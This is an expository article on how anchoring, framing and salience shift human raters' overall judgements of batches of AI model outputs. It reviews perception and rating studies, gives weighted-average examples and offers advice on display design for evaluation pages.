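# Anchoring and framing effects in human ratings of batches of model outputs

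## What a batch rating is and what it can measure

Anchoring and framing effects are systematic shifts in judgement that come from the circumstances in which a person judges. In anchoring, a number or item seen earlier pulls a later judgement towards it. In framing, a change in a question's wording, or in the kind of answer it asks for, can change the judgement even though the facts stay the same. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described anchoring in a 1974 paper and framing in a 1981 paper. Both effects matter when evaluating AI models because developers rely on human raters to compare models, and those raters often look at several outputs before giving one verdict on all of them.

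A batch is a set of outputs from one model or system that a rater judges as a whole. The overall rating is the single score or choice the rater gives the batch, and an item rating is a score for one output. Two batches can have the same average quality and still get different overall ratings, for instance because one contains a glaring failure. Whether the rater has made a mistake depends on what the rating was supposed to measure.

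### Where people give overall ratings

*Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (2022) used batch ratings to compare image generators. It introduced DrawBench, a collection of about 200 text prompts. For each prompt, a rater saw two sets of eight images, one set from each model, that had not been selected for quality. The rater then said which set was of higher quality and which matched the caption better, or declared indifference. Each of the 11 prompt categories had 25 raters. Neither question specified how to combine judgments of eight images into one answer.

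Users often judge models without a protocol, by trying them on a handful of their own tasks and forming an impression. They call this "vibe-testing". In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 volunteers from social media, nearly all of them technical people who use AI tools daily, and 82% said they had done it. Their most common methods were trying tasks from their own work and comparing outputs side by side. The sample is too small and self-selected to show how common the habit is among users in general.

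A conversation is also a batch, but each reply depends on the ones before it. Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, asked paid online workers to chat with a bot for six messages each. In one version, workers marked each of the bot's replies as engaging, human-like, interesting or none of these, and at the end scored the bot from 1 to 5 on related questions. Safety audits can also combine ratings of single outputs with a rating of the whole batch. Müller (2025), in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, asked people to score a detection system on ten images one at a time, and then on the whole sequence.

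Researchers combine item ratings with a formula that anyone can inspect, whereas a rater giving an overall rating combines their judgments mentally. An overall rating requires only one score for ten outputs instead of ten, and it can reflect faults that no item rating would show. Smith and colleagues give repetition and contradiction as examples. Ten poems that all open with the same line might each deserve a 6 when read alone, but someone who reads all ten could reasonably give the batch a 4. An overall rating that differs from the average of the item ratings is therefore not necessarily wrong.

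Dialogue research suggests that people differ in how they combine judgments of single items into a rating of the whole. *User Response and Sentiment Prediction for Automatic Dialogue Evaluation* (2021) reports that the mean of the ratings for single turns tracked outside annotators' ratings of the full dialogue reasonably well, but not the users' own. *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* (2022) reports that outside annotators' ratings matched users' satisfaction more closely for single turns than for whole sessions. Some of this gap may arise because users know what they wanted from a session and outside annotators have to guess, rather than from how people average.

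### Terms for what can shift a rating

If a rating page displays the previous model's average, 6.2, and a rater gives a batch of summaries a 6 instead of the 5 they would otherwise have given, the average has anchored the rating. An output can also be an anchor. Elangovan, Liu and colleagues (2024) warn in their position paper, *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework*, that if the same model always comes first on the screen, the rater's first impression of it can influence the rest of the evaluation. The warning applies general psychology to language models without a new experiment.

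*Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) summarises the classic form of framing, in which people prefer a sure outcome when consequences are presented as gains and take more risks when the same consequences are presented as losses. With model outputs, a rater might approve a batch when told that nine of its ten answers are correct, but reject the same batch when told that one of the ten is wrong.

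Salience is how strongly an item draws attention, whether because of how it looks, how extreme it is or how relevant it is to the question. A portrait of someone with six fingers on one hand is salient among nine ordinary portraits. A rater who is thinking about style may miss a wrong dose in a medical answer, but notice it when asked about safety.

Assimilation is a shift in a rating towards the context item, and contrast is a shift away from it. When a rater reads a middling essay straight after an excellent one, assimilation raises the middling essay's score, while contrast lowers it because the essay looks poor by comparison. Either can happen with the same pair of essays, so the claim that earlier outputs influence later ratings doesn't predict whether a score will rise or fall.

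An ensemble judgement is an estimate of a summary property of a set, such as its average, without a separate report on each member. For example, a rater might glance over a grid of sixteen generated faces and say how realistic they are overall. People do this well with simple shapes. In *Comparing explicit and implicit ensemble perception*, Khayat, Pavlovskaya and Hochstein (2023) showed 96 online workers sets of eight circles, lines or discs, either together for half a second or in rapid succession. When asked which of two test items had been in the set, the workers tended to choose the one closer to the set's mean, even if it had never appeared. They were even more precise when asked directly about the mean.

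That is encouraging for overall ratings, but no circle in these sets differed greatly in size from all the others. Neighbouring sizes within a set were less than 5 steps apart on a 30-step scale. A batch of model outputs can include one that is very different from the rest, and raters cannot take in ten paragraphs in half a second.

### A weighted average of the outputs

A simple model makes it possible to state what "one output counted too much" means. Let q₁ to qₙ be the qualities of the n outputs on the rating scale, and w₁ to wₙ their weights, where a weight is how much an output counts relative to the others. Then:

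overall rating = (w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + … + wₙqₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ) + noise

The first term is the ordinary mean if all weights are equal, and the quality of a single output if that output has all the weight. Salience affects the weights, so a conspicuous failure may count two or three times as much as an unremarkable success. When a rater anchors on a displayed score, that score acts like an extra item in the batch with its own weight.

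The noise term covers everything that would differ if the same person rated the same batch again, and it is considerable. Elangovan and colleagues cite research on recommender systems in which 65% of users changed their rating of an item when they rated it again soon after, and note that very good and very bad ratings tend to be more stable. A larger panel averages out noise that is independent from rater to rater, but it doesn't remove unequal weights that all the raters share.

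The model leaves out properties of the set as a whole, such as the repeated opening line of the ten poems. It also treats each weight as fixed, although a second failure may count for less once the rater has seen the first.

### Two batches and five answers

Take a scale from 1 (very poor) to 7 (excellent). The ten outputs of batch A have item ratings of 6, 6, 5, 6, 5, 6, 5, 6, 7 and 1. Batch B has ten outputs rated 5. The target quantity is whatever the overall rating is meant to measure, and five candidates give these results:

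| Target quantity | Batch A | Batch B | Better batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5.3 | 5.0 | A |
| Median | 6 | 5 | A |
| Worst output | 1 | 5 | B |
| Best output | 7 | 5 | A |
| Share of outputs below 4 | 10% | 0% | B |

The outputs are the same in every row. In the weighted average, a little extra weight on the bad output is enough to reverse the ranking in the first row. If A's nine good outputs each have a weight of 1 and the bad one has a weight of w, the batch scores (52 + w) / (9 + w), which equals 5.0 when w is 1.75. A rater who counts the failure twice as much as any other output scores A at about 4.9, below B.

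Giving some outputs in a batch more weight than others is an error only if it conflicts with what the rating is meant to measure. If the rating is meant to measure the mean, every output should count equally. The mean suits a user who will receive one output at random and have to use it, assuming each point on the scale is worth the same. A safety reviewer has a different purpose. If nine outputs are good but the tenth, rated 1, gives usable instructions for a poison, the reviewer can let that one output decide the whole rating.

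The reviewer has a different problem, because the worst output in a batch depends on how many outputs the batch contains. A model that fails 1% of the time will produce a batch of ten with no failures about 90% of the time, so the lack of failures in Batch B is weak evidence that its model is safe.

The user at the other extreme generates several images and keeps one. *Text-to-Image Generation for Vocabulary Learning Using the Keyword Method* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants chose the best image from generated sets, with 50 choices planned for each participant. The failure in batch A hardly matters to such a user. The best of four outputs drawn at random from A has an expected rating of about 6.4, compared with 5 for B.

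This advantage exists only if the user can recognise the best output. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) tested this by having a model that reads images and text choose one of 16 images for each prompt. The model chose a correct image for 58.8% of prompts, and for only 60.3% when it had 32 images to choose from, although the 32 often included correct images that it passed over. The quality of the best output can therefore differ from the quality of the output the user ends up with, and researchers studying "best of several" should specify which they are measuring.

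### What "How good is this batch?" leaves open

A rater given only this question has to decide without guidance which row of the table to use. Two raters could agree on all twenty item ratings above and still disagree about the batches, because one averages and the other looks for the worst case. If a panel is divided equally between these two methods, its ratings will split evenly. An analyst would probably read the split as a tie between the models or as careless rating, even though every rater was consistent and the split arose because the question didn't specify which row to use.

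Low agreement between raters is common enough to matter. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), three people scored the same submissions from tasks in image generation, outreach and acronym building, and the average correlation between any two of them was 0.298. Agreement was this low even though each rating covered a single submission, so raters did not have to combine judgments of several outputs. The low correlation could reflect noise or different ideas of quality, and it is not enough on its own to tell them apart.

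Some evaluators leave the question open on purpose. *Imagen 3* (2024), Google's report on its image generator, asked raters which of two images they would prefer to see if they were using the tool, and let them decide which aspects of quality mattered, because real users do the same. It also asked which image better captured the intent of the prompt, and instructed raters to ignore defects when answering that question. The open question is defensible for pairs of single images when the target is user preference. With batches, raters must also decide how to combine their judgments of the individual images, and real users would do this differently depending on whether they plan to keep one image or publish all of them.

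Whether raters compare models or score them also partly determines what is measured. In *Repairing the Cracked Foundation*, a survey of evaluation practice for generated text, Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam (2022) distinguish selecting the best model from characterising how good it is, and argue that common methods serve mainly the first purpose. A panel that prefers model A to model B on mean rating has selected a model, but that preference does not record that one output in ten is a failure. They also doubt that any single number can describe a text generator, and cite an analysis of summaries in which human ratings of language quality and of coverage of the source were almost uncorrelated. Where that holds, even a rating of a single output depends on how fluency is weighted against content, and the rating does not show those weights.

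### Direct experiments on batches of model outputs

Müller's three experiments come closest to testing how people get from rating single items to rating the whole. Each had 33 lay participants, who saw 48 sequences of ten photographs of people near railway tracks. Red highlights marked the people whom an AI had supposedly detected. For each image, participants answered "How well has the AI done its job?" on a scale from 0 to 100. Then they watched the sequence again and rated it as a whole.

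When the highlights were perfect, the two methods gave nearly the same rating (in the first experiment, 95.4 for the average of the images and 95.0 for the sequence). When there were errors, the overall rating was always lower than the average of the image ratings, by about 5 to 15 points across the three experiments. For example, sequences in which the AI missed clearly visible people averaged 69.0 when rated image by image and 53.9 when rated as a whole.

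Participants would produce this gap if they gave more weight to the bad images. They would also produce it if they were judging a fault that only shows across the sequence. An AI that finds a person in one image and loses her in a later one has done something worse than either image shows alone, and some participants complained about this. The order of the task may also contribute, because the same people had just rated ten items individually.

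Another result fits poorly with any fixed set of weights. In the first experiment, sequences with errors in two of ten images scored 68.9, those with three scored 55.5, and those with errors in all ten scored 57.8. The sequences also differed in other respects, but these overall ratings would be nearly useless as a measure of the share of failures beyond two errors in ten. Participants also did not keep to what they had been asked to rate. They had been told that the AI could not assess danger, yet when it missed hard-to-see people, ratings averaged 36.3 if those people were on the tracks close to the train and 81.9 if they were far away and off the tracks.

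A more specific question helps but does not remove the difficulty. In *How Accurate Does It Feel?*, Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues (2023) showed 225 people 30 sentences, each labelled as describing a laptop or a jacket, and then asked how many labels were correct. In three versions, 22 of the 30 labels (73%) were correct. Average estimates were 66% when the errors were on easy sentences, 73% when they were on difficult ones and 78% when they were on sentences that fitted both products.

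The participants' item judgements suggest that obvious errors did not weigh more in their final estimates. They had accepted 64%, 79% and 86% of the labels in the three versions, and their final estimates followed these rates but differed less between versions. In the version with obvious errors, the estimate was even slightly above the share of labels they had accepted. Without the item judgements, nobody could have told whether the estimates differed because participants weighted the errors differently or because they perceived the labels' quality differently.

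*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) used bids instead of ratings. Its 577 participants watched a tool attempt ten diagrams, with one, three or five errors, and then bid for the chance to use it on new tasks for a reward of 50 cents per success. Mean bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents. Someone indifferent to risk who expected the same success rates to continue would have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents. By that standard, participants lowered their bids far too little as errors increased. Errors on easy diagrams did not lower bids significantly more than errors on hard ones. Participants saw a summary with the percentage of errors before they bid, which may have reduced the influence of particular failures on their impression of the tool.

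These three studies tested about 900 people in total, and the experimenters planted the errors in all of them. Papenmeier and colleagues did not tell participants that a machine had produced the labels. In all three studies, participants were never asked for an overall rating of essays or open-ended answers while one output changed and the rest stayed fixed. That experiment would directly measure the changed output's weight in the overall rating. Most of what psychologists know about anchoring, framing and averaging comes from research using numbers, gambles, faces and simple shapes. That research is good evidence about how people combine what they see, but its effect sizes should not be applied to a batch of generated text without a pilot study.

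## How conspicuous and extreme outputs pull the overall rating

To show that salience gives an item extra weight, an experimenter must make it more conspicuous without changing any value in the set. Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) did this with numbers in *The influence of attention on value integration*. Participants watched two side-by-side streams of 12 two-digit numbers, with about three new pairs per second, and imagined that the numbers were past slot machine payouts. They then chose the stream with the higher average.

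### One coloured number

Both streams contained the same 12 numbers in opposite orders, so neither average was higher. One number in one stream was red and the rest were grey. The red number was either the highest or the lowest in its stream, and the experimenters told participants that it gave no clue to the answer. Twenty students took part, and the analysis left out one who always chose the stream with the red number.

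The other 19 chose the stream with the red number on 61% of trials when that number was the highest and on 44% when it was the lowest. When all the numbers were grey, they chose the left stream 52% of the time, which is consistent with guessing. Another 20 students did the same task with a green number. They chose its stream on 68% of trials when it was the highest and on 49% when it was the lowest, so a highlighted low number did not put them off the stream. Colour may therefore have attracted some choices regardless of the number's value, in addition to the effect of the value itself.

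These percentages show that the coloured number got extra weight, but not how much, because the averages were equal and even a tiny extra weight could decide a trial. Kunar and colleagues ran a third experiment in which one stream averaged 60 and the other 40. Participants chose the better stream on 88.7% of trials when all the numbers were grey and on 86.2% when one was red. Accuracy fell when the red number was a low number in the better stream or a high number in the worse one. Otherwise the red number made no detectable difference, perhaps because accuracy was already near its maximum. If the same is true of ratings of model outputs, highlighting one output is unlikely to hide a large difference between two models, but it could decide a comparison between two that are close.

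Kunar and colleagues also describe an experiment by Towal, Mormann and Koch in which people looked at a grid of four snack foods and chose one to eat. Models predicted the choices best when they included both how much a person liked each snack and how visually salient it was. The task resembles a user picking one image to keep from a grid of four, but it does not show how that user would rate the whole grid.

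### Extreme values attract attention by themselves

A bad output usually stands out because of its content rather than its colour. Kunar and colleagues tested this kind of salience in four further experiments, each with 20 participants. Participants saw a single stream of about 11 numbers a second, in which the third number was either extreme (96 to 99) or middling (48 to 51). They judged whether the stream's average was above or below 50, and whether a later number had been 19 or 21. If the extreme number used up attention, they should have been worse at spotting the later one.

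Participants were slightly worse at identifying a number that came after an extreme number. They were correct on 66% of trials, compared with 69% after a middling number, where guessing would give 50%. With extremely low numbers (1 to 4), the figures were 65% and 69%. Accuracy was still lower after an extreme number, at 68% compared with 72%, when participants no longer had to judge the average, so the effect was not just a strategy for estimating averages. In the last experiment, which had twice as many trials, accuracy was reliably lower when the target came two places after the extreme number, but not when it came eight places after.

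Kunar and colleagues measured attention. They did not estimate how far the extreme number moved the judged average, and they excluded the trials on which participants got the average wrong. A rater could notice a terrible output at once and still give it no more weight than the others. The lapse in attention also lasted a fraction of a second, so a rater who reads at her own pace won't necessarily miss the output that follows a shocking one.

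### The amplification effect

The amplification effect is people's tendency to judge a set's average as more extreme than it is. Kanaya, Hayashi and Whitney (2018), in *Exaggerated groups*, demonstrated it with flickering discs. Twenty observers saw 1, 4, 8 or 14 discs of different sizes for three seconds and compared their average size with that of a single disc shown afterwards. In a separate session they compared average flicker rates. The more discs there were, the larger the average size and the faster the average flicker seemed.

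To explain this, Kanaya and colleagues propose that people give extra weight to roughly the √n most salient items in a set of n. Observers' estimates became more precise when the number of discs rose from one to four, but not when it rose further, which suggests that they combined only two to four discs. If they had picked those discs at random, their estimates would have varied without drifting in one direction, so the upward drift suggests that the largest and fastest discs counted more.

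Suppose qualities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the true average is 0.5. A person who averages only the top two of four items gets 0.70 on average. This rises to 0.80 for the top three of nine and 0.85 for the top four of 16. As the set grows, the favoured items become a smaller and more extreme share of it. Real observers probably don't ignore the remaining items completely, so these figures overstate the effect.

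A second experiment counts against the simpler explanation that people confuse "more discs" with "bigger discs". Observers judged four identical discs to be no larger than one disc, but four very different discs with the same average seemed larger. A third experiment tested whether large discs and fast-flickering discs are salient, and participants found them more quickly among other discs than small or slow ones.

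With discs, the salient end of the scale is always the top, but with quality it can be either end. A failure stands out in a batch of mostly good answers, and a single success may stand out in a batch of poor ones. If amplification applies to such batches, it would lower the rating of the good batch and raise that of the poor one. It would also make ratings depend on batch size, so a study that shows 4 images from one model and 16 from another could find a difference unrelated to the models.

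### Crowds of faces

Faces are closer than discs to what raters see. Goldenberg and colleagues reported in 2021 that people overestimate the average emotion of a crowd. *The effects of race, gender, and alcohol cues on anger perception* (Summerell, Shuttleworth and colleagues, 2025) describes how participants in that research overestimated the anger of 12 faces more than the anger of a single face, and how the gap grew steadily with the number of faces. *Role of facial familiarity and emotional expression intensity in ensemble emotion perception* (Awad, Emery and Mareschal, 2023) adds that the effect was stronger with longer viewing and that the participants who showed it most also looked longest at emotional faces. Goldenberg and colleagues concluded that intense faces hold attention and so contribute too much to people's estimate of the average.

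Summerell and colleagues repeated the test in three experiments. On each trial, participants saw, for 1.8 seconds, either one face or 12 versions of the same face with different degrees of anger. They then rated the average anger from 1 to 50. In the first experiment, 145 online workers overestimated the anger of crowds by 1.36 points more than that of single faces. In the second, the difference was 1.13 points among 110 workers. In the third, about 140 Australian students instead overestimated the anger of single faces by 0.38 points more than that of crowds.

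On a 7-point scale, the two positive results would be about 0.17 and 0.14 points, roughly half of the 0.3 points that separate the means of batches A and B. The crowd's race mattered more than its size. In the second and third experiments, participants overestimated the anger of White crowds by 1.71 and 1.86 points more than that of Black crowds, although with single faces they overestimated Black people's anger more. Summerell and colleagues had predicted that participants would overestimate the anger of Black crowds more. Amplification therefore does not seem to be a constant that a researcher could subtract from every rating.

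Awad and colleagues isolated the effect of one intense item on how people judge a set. They showed 28 women sets of four faces, each of a different person, for three seconds per set. In some sets, one face was fully angry, two were half-strength happy and one was neutral, so the emotions cancelled out on the experimenters' scale. Participants still saw these sets as angry. When the intense face was happy and the two milder ones were angry, they saw the set as happy.

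A later rating task allows a rough estimate of the intense face's weight. Participants gave full-strength expressions an average intensity of 74 out of 100 and half-strength ones 53. If those values apply to the sets, and a neutral face counts as zero, the intense face needed about 1.4 times the weight of each milder face just to balance the two of them. Its actual weight must have been higher, because the judged average leaned toward the intense face. The rated faces were not the ones in these sets, so the figure indicates only an order of magnitude.

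Participants in this experiment looked about equally often at all four faces, so the eye tracking does not support the idea that intense faces count more because people look at them longer. Unlike Goldenberg and colleagues, Awad and colleagues used different people and mixed emotions, which may explain why their results disagree. In a rating study, then, a log of how long each output was on screen might not show which output dominated the rating.

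### What the rater brings to the batch

An item can also stand out because of the observer's past experience. Dodgson and Raymond (2019), in *Value associations bias ensemble perception*, first taught participants that judging circles of one colour accurately could earn 1,000 points, worth five pence, while another colour earned at most 10 points. They then stopped the rewards and showed 12 circles in three colours for a fifth of a second. Participants adjusted a grey circle to match the average size of all 12. Their estimates of the average area were about 4% larger when the four largest circles had the high-reward colour than when the four smallest did.

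Dodgson and Raymond repeated the test with a different group and followed the circles immediately with a coloured pattern, which interrupts further visual processing. The rewarded colour no longer had a detectable effect, and estimates of the average became more accurate overall. Dodgson and Raymond infer that people first form a quick average to which most items contribute, and then, given time, mix in one or two items they remember individually. A rater who has read ten paragraphs has had plenty of time to do this. If this account extends to text, people's accuracy in quickly averaging simple shapes is poor evidence that their overall ratings of text will be accurate.

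Familiarity had a similar effect in another experiment by Awad and colleagues, in which half of the women knew some of the people in the photographs. When a set contained a mild expression on a familiar face and an intense one on a stranger's, the women who knew the familiar person judged the average to be closer to her expression, while those who knew none of the faces leaned towards the intense one.

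Familiarity may have changed an item's value q in the weighted average as well as its weight w. When rating single faces, women who knew the people gave their expressions an average intensity of 70 out of 100, while women who did not know them gave 58. Likewise, a rater might favour an answer to her own prompt because she thinks it is better or because she remembers it more clearly.

Raters also differ in what stands out to them. Lin, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Depressive Tendency Biases Ensemble Perception of Emotional Faces*, showed 63 students sets of four faces spaced evenly around their average on a 50-step range from angry to happy. After two seconds, students with few depressive symptoms judged the average to be 1.7 steps angrier than it was, and those with many symptoms judged it 2.9 steps angrier. In another group, who saw the faces for only a twentieth of a second, the difference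 between students with many and few symptoms disappeared. The size of a panel's shared bias would therefore depend on who was on the panel.

### Evidence that conspicuous items count for less

Luo, Bartlett and Nicholls (2025), in *Stay calm in crowds*, expected emotional faces to count extra but mostly found the opposite. Their four online experiments, with 584 people in the analysis, used grids of 30 faces, with 10 to 20 showing one expression and the rest showing another. Participants decided whether the two expressions were equally common. If angry faces counted extra, a grid should have seemed balanced when fewer than 15 were angry.

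When photographs were shown for five seconds, the point of apparent balance was 15.14 angry faces or 15.12 happy ones, with the rest neutral. Luo and colleagues wondered whether participants had looked away from the emotional faces during such a long display, so they compared two seconds with five using drawn faces. The balance points were 15.32 at two seconds and 15.21 at five, which was not a significant difference. When another group had to say whether there were more angry or more neutral faces, the balance point rose to 15.86.

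These figures can be converted into weights. If a neutral face has a weight of 1 and a grid of 30 faces seems balanced when *a* of them are emotional, each emotional face has a weight of (30 − *a*)/*a*. That weight is 0.96 to 0.98 in the first two experiments and 0.89 for the question about which was more common. The effect is consistent but small, and the method for "same or different" answers probably makes it look even smaller, because it averages over grids centred on 15.

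One experiment gave a result in the opposite direction. When Luo and colleagues mixed angry and happy photographs, without neutral ones, the point of balance was 14.88 angry faces, which gives an angry face 1.02 times the weight of a happy one. Drawn faces did not produce a significant difference. Luo and colleagues conjecture that people suppress their attention to emotional faces to concentrate on estimating numbers, but they did not measure attention.

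Older studies also found that people discount outliers when they average. Haberman and Whitney reported in 2010 that observers give less weight to faces with outlying expressions when judging the average expression of a set. In 2011, De Gardelle and Summerfield described "robust averaging", in which items far from the rest count less towards a perceptual judgement. Whitney is also one of the three researchers who demonstrated amplification with discs, so the difference between the two findings is not simply a difference between laboratories.

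Discounting extreme values can be sensible because they may be measurement errors, and statisticians sometimes drop the highest and lowest values before averaging for this reason. A rater might likewise ignore a garbled answer if she thinks a server fault caused it, and give it extra weight if she thinks it shows a typical weakness of the model. Raters may plausibly make this distinction when judging model outputs, but the experiments with discs and faces did not test it.

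### What separates the two sets of results

The experiments differ in several ways at once, and no single difference accounts for all the results.

| Study | Judgement | Items and viewing time | What stood out | Apparent weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kunar and colleagues | Which stream has the higher average | 12 numbers per stream, 0.3 s each | A coloured number | Higher |
| Kanaya and colleagues | Average size or flicker | 1 to 14 discs, 3 s | Large or fast discs | Higher |
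| Summerell and colleagues | Average anger | 1 or 12 faces, 1.8 s | Angrier faces | Higher in two experiments, not in the third |
| Awad and colleagues | Average emotion | 4 faces, 3 s | One intense or familiar face | Higher |
| Dodgson and Raymond | Average size | 12 circles, 0.2 s | A rewarded colour | Higher, but no detectable effect with a mask |
| Luo and colleagues | Equal numbers, or which is more common | 30 faces, 2 or 5 s | Emotional faces among neutral ones | Slightly lower |

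The clearest difference is the task. The studies that found extra weight asked for an average, while Luo and colleagues asked people to compare counts. A face that is twice as angry should raise an average twice as much, but it still adds only one to a count. The earlier results on AI output loosely fit this pattern. Errors may have counted extra when Müller asked how well the AI had done, but obvious errors did not seem to when Papenmeier and colleagues asked how many labels were correct. Those two studies also differed in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. The task also cannot explain the older findings, in which people discounted outliers while averaging.

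The kind of outlier matters too. Luo and colleagues cite a study by Bucher and Voss in which people overestimated the number of angry faces only when those faces were in the minority. One failure among ten outputs is closer to that case than to the grids Luo and colleagues used, where at least a third of the faces were always emotional. Luo and colleagues also note that earlier researchers found that people sometimes discounted outliers and sometimes overweighted them, depending on how much the emotions in the set varied, and that their own experiments did not examine extreme values.

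Viewing time seems to matter mainly for averages. The reward effect disappeared when a mask cut processing short, and amplification of crowd emotion increased with longer viewing. In the counting task, however, people underestimated the number of emotional faces after both two and five seconds. Set size explains less, because amplification did not always grow with the number of items. Grids of 30 mostly produced a small effect in the opposite direction, rather than more amplification than crowds of 12.

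In a typical batch rating, raters make an average-like judgement with no time limit, and a failure in a good batch is rare and extreme. Most of these conditions favour giving the failure extra weight, but researchers should not assume that raters will do so, because there is also evidence of discounting.

### Which outputs count as extreme

Researchers also disagree about which items receive the extra weight. One account limits it to the best and worst items in a set, drawing on the peak-end rule for remembered experiences. In the other, weight grows with distance from the centre, so a second bad output counts almost as much as the worst one. Most of the evidence comes from gambling tasks in which people learn the payoffs by experience.

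Ludvig, McMillan and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Initial Experiences on Risky Choice*, used a standard version of the task. Students chose between a door that always gave 20 points and one that gave 0 or 40, and between a door that always gave 60 and one that gave 40 or 80. When a risky door's two outcomes were equally likely, it gave the same number of points on average as the safe door beside it. In one experiment, with 192 students, people chose the risky door 18 to 25 percentage points more often in the high-value pair than in the low-value pair. The high-value risky door could give the best outcome in the game, and the low-value one could give the worst. Both accounts predict this result, because 0 and 80 are the extremes of the range and are equally far from its centre.

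Holwerda and Newell (2020), in *What is an extreme outcome in risky choice?*, tried to separate the accounts. In their first experiment, 210 students chose between a safe 50 points and an equal chance of 10 or 90. Other options in the game gave payoffs clustered near 10 for some students and near 90 for others. If a payoff gets more weight the further it is from the rest, the students who saw mostly low payoffs should have gambled more often, because 90 was the outlier for them. They gambled slightly less often than the others, but the difference was too uncertain to establish its direction.

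The memory results were different. When participants saw the risky option again, the payoff further from the average was more likely to come to mind first, and on average they also overestimated how often it had occurred. In a second experiment, with 130 students, Holwerda and Newell made sure that the options of interest never gave the best or worst payoff in the game. The choices again did not fit the distance account, nor did they fit the idea that only the best and worst payoffs count.

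The experiment involved choices between gambles rather than ratings of quality, so it is only indirect evidence about batch ratings. Because memory and choice diverged in the experiment, the output that raters mention first when they explain a rating may not be the one that determined it. What counts as extreme also depends on the other items people have seen. Ludvig and colleagues found that an option with more extreme payoffs affected choices if it was present from the start, but not if it was introduced later. A 2 out of 7 may therefore stand out less to a rater whose first few batches contained many 1s.

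### Batch A with unequal weights

Batch A's overall rating depends on how much weight its extreme outputs get. Its ten item ratings, which include one failure rated 1 and a best output rated 7, add up to 53. If the failure has three times the weight of any other output, the overall rating is 55/12, or 4.58. If the best output has triple weight instead, the rating is 67/12, or 5.58. Batch B's rating is 5.0 under any weights because all its outputs are rated 5.

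| Weights in batch A | Overall rating | Compared with batch B (5.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Failure ignored | 5.78 | Above |
| Best output tripled | 5.58 | Above |
| All equal | 5.30 | Above |
| Best and worst both tripled | 4.93 | Below |
| 1 plus the distance from the mean | 4.64 | Below |
| Worst output tripled | 4.58 | Below |

The changes are unequal because the worst output is 4.3 points below the mean and the best only 1.7 above it. Giving an output of quality q extra weight k in a batch of n with mean m shifts the rating by k(q − m)/(n + k). With k = 2, the worst output lowers the rating by 0.72 and the best raises it by 0.28. A rater who gives both extremes the same extra weight therefore still puts A below B, even if she has no special dislike of failures.

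The two accounts of extremity produce the same ranking here for different reasons. Under the best-and-worst account, the 7 has as much weight as the 1, even though five other outputs score 6. When weight grows with distance, as in the fifth row, the 1 has about twice the weight of the 7. A study could distinguish the accounts by adding a second failure rated 2. The 2 would receive almost as much extra weight as the 1 if distance matters, but no extra weight if only the best and worst outputs matter.

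The tripled weight is illustrative rather than measured. The rough calculation from the emotional faces puts the weight of an intense item somewhere above 1.4. The two batches tie at a weight of 1.75, so the evidence is compatible with either ranking.

### Displaying the batch

None of these experiments compared layouts for a batch of model outputs, so recommendations about display are inferences from them. When the goal is to estimate the mean, the display should not make any output stand out for reasons unrelated to its content. Images should have the same dimensions, because people find large objects quickly and, in the disc experiments, large items dominated the average. Text should have the same font, column width and preview length. Longer answers should stay longer, since length is part of what the rater judges.

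Kanaya and colleagues cite a finding by Li and Yeh that items on the left of a display influence the judged average size more than those on the right. The software can shuffle the grid positions for each rater so that no output benefits from the same position across all raters. Both models should also contribute the same number of outputs, because amplification can depend on the number of outputs.

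Highlighted examples are the closest equivalent of the red number. A rating page should not enlarge a "representative" output, pin one to the top or put a coloured warning beside one that an automatic filter flagged. Telling raters to ignore the highlight is probably not enough, since Kunar and colleagues told their participants that the colour was uninformative and it still affected their choices. But in a safety review that aims to find the worst output, a warning can help the reviewer find it, provided that the filter flags outputs from both models by the same rule.

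Raters should also open every output before the page accepts an overall rating. If a page shows three answers in full and hides seven behind a link, some raters will judge the batch by those three alone. Software can require a click on each answer, although a click does not prove that the rater read it. After opening them all, raters should return to a view that displays every output the same way. Otherwise the last one they opened stays enlarged while they choose a score.

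## Asking which batch is better or which is worse

The question affects which outputs stand out to a rater, even when all of them have the same size and font. Raters look for strengths when picking the better of two batches and for faults when picking the worse. With only two batches and no ties, the questions are logically equivalent, since the batch that isn't better must be worse. In practice, people sometimes pick the same option both times, and it tends to be the one with the wider spread between its strengths and its faults.

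### One stream, picked as both better and worse

Tsetsos, Chater and Usher (2012), in *Salience driven value integration explains decision biases and preference reversal*, showed participants rapid streams of numbers and asked them to choose between the streams. Participants usually found the stream with the higher mean, but late numbers influenced their choice more than early ones, and they favoured streams with more variable values. When they had to reject the worst stream instead, they tended to reject the more variable one.

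The participants treated the variable stream as both better and worse than the steady one, depending on what they were looking for. A taste for risk would not produce this pattern, because someone who likes variation would choose the variable stream under one question and not reject it under the other.

To explain this, Tsetsos and colleagues propose that people add up the values in each stream, weighting each value by its salience. At every moment, a participant ranks the numbers on the screen. She gives more weight to the higher number if she wants the better stream and to the lower number if she wants the worse one. She then adds the weighted numbers to a running total for each stream. The totals leak, so the early numbers have partly faded by the time she chooses. In *Value psychophysics*, a conference abstract on the same work, Tsetsos, Usher and Chater (2012) confirm that the framing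 of the task determines whether higher or lower numbers get more weight.

Suppose a steady stream contains 50, 50, 50, 50 and a variable one contains 70, 30, 70, 30, so both average 50. Suppose also that in each pair, the number that doesn't fit the goal counts for only 80% of its value. This example leaves out the leak for now.

| Question | Number that counts for less | Steady total | Variable total | Stream picked |
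|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which is higher? | The lower one in each pair | 180 | 188 | Variable |
| Which is lower? | The higher one in each pair | 180 | 172 | Variable |

The bias depends on the spread. Suppose the variable stream alternates between *s* above and *s* below the steady one, and the unwanted number in each pair loses a fraction *d* of its value. Over every two pairs, the variable stream then comes out *ds* ahead under one question and *ds* behind under the other. Here the difference is 0.2 × 20, or 4 points. Two streams with no spread would show no bias, however strongly the goal affected the weights.

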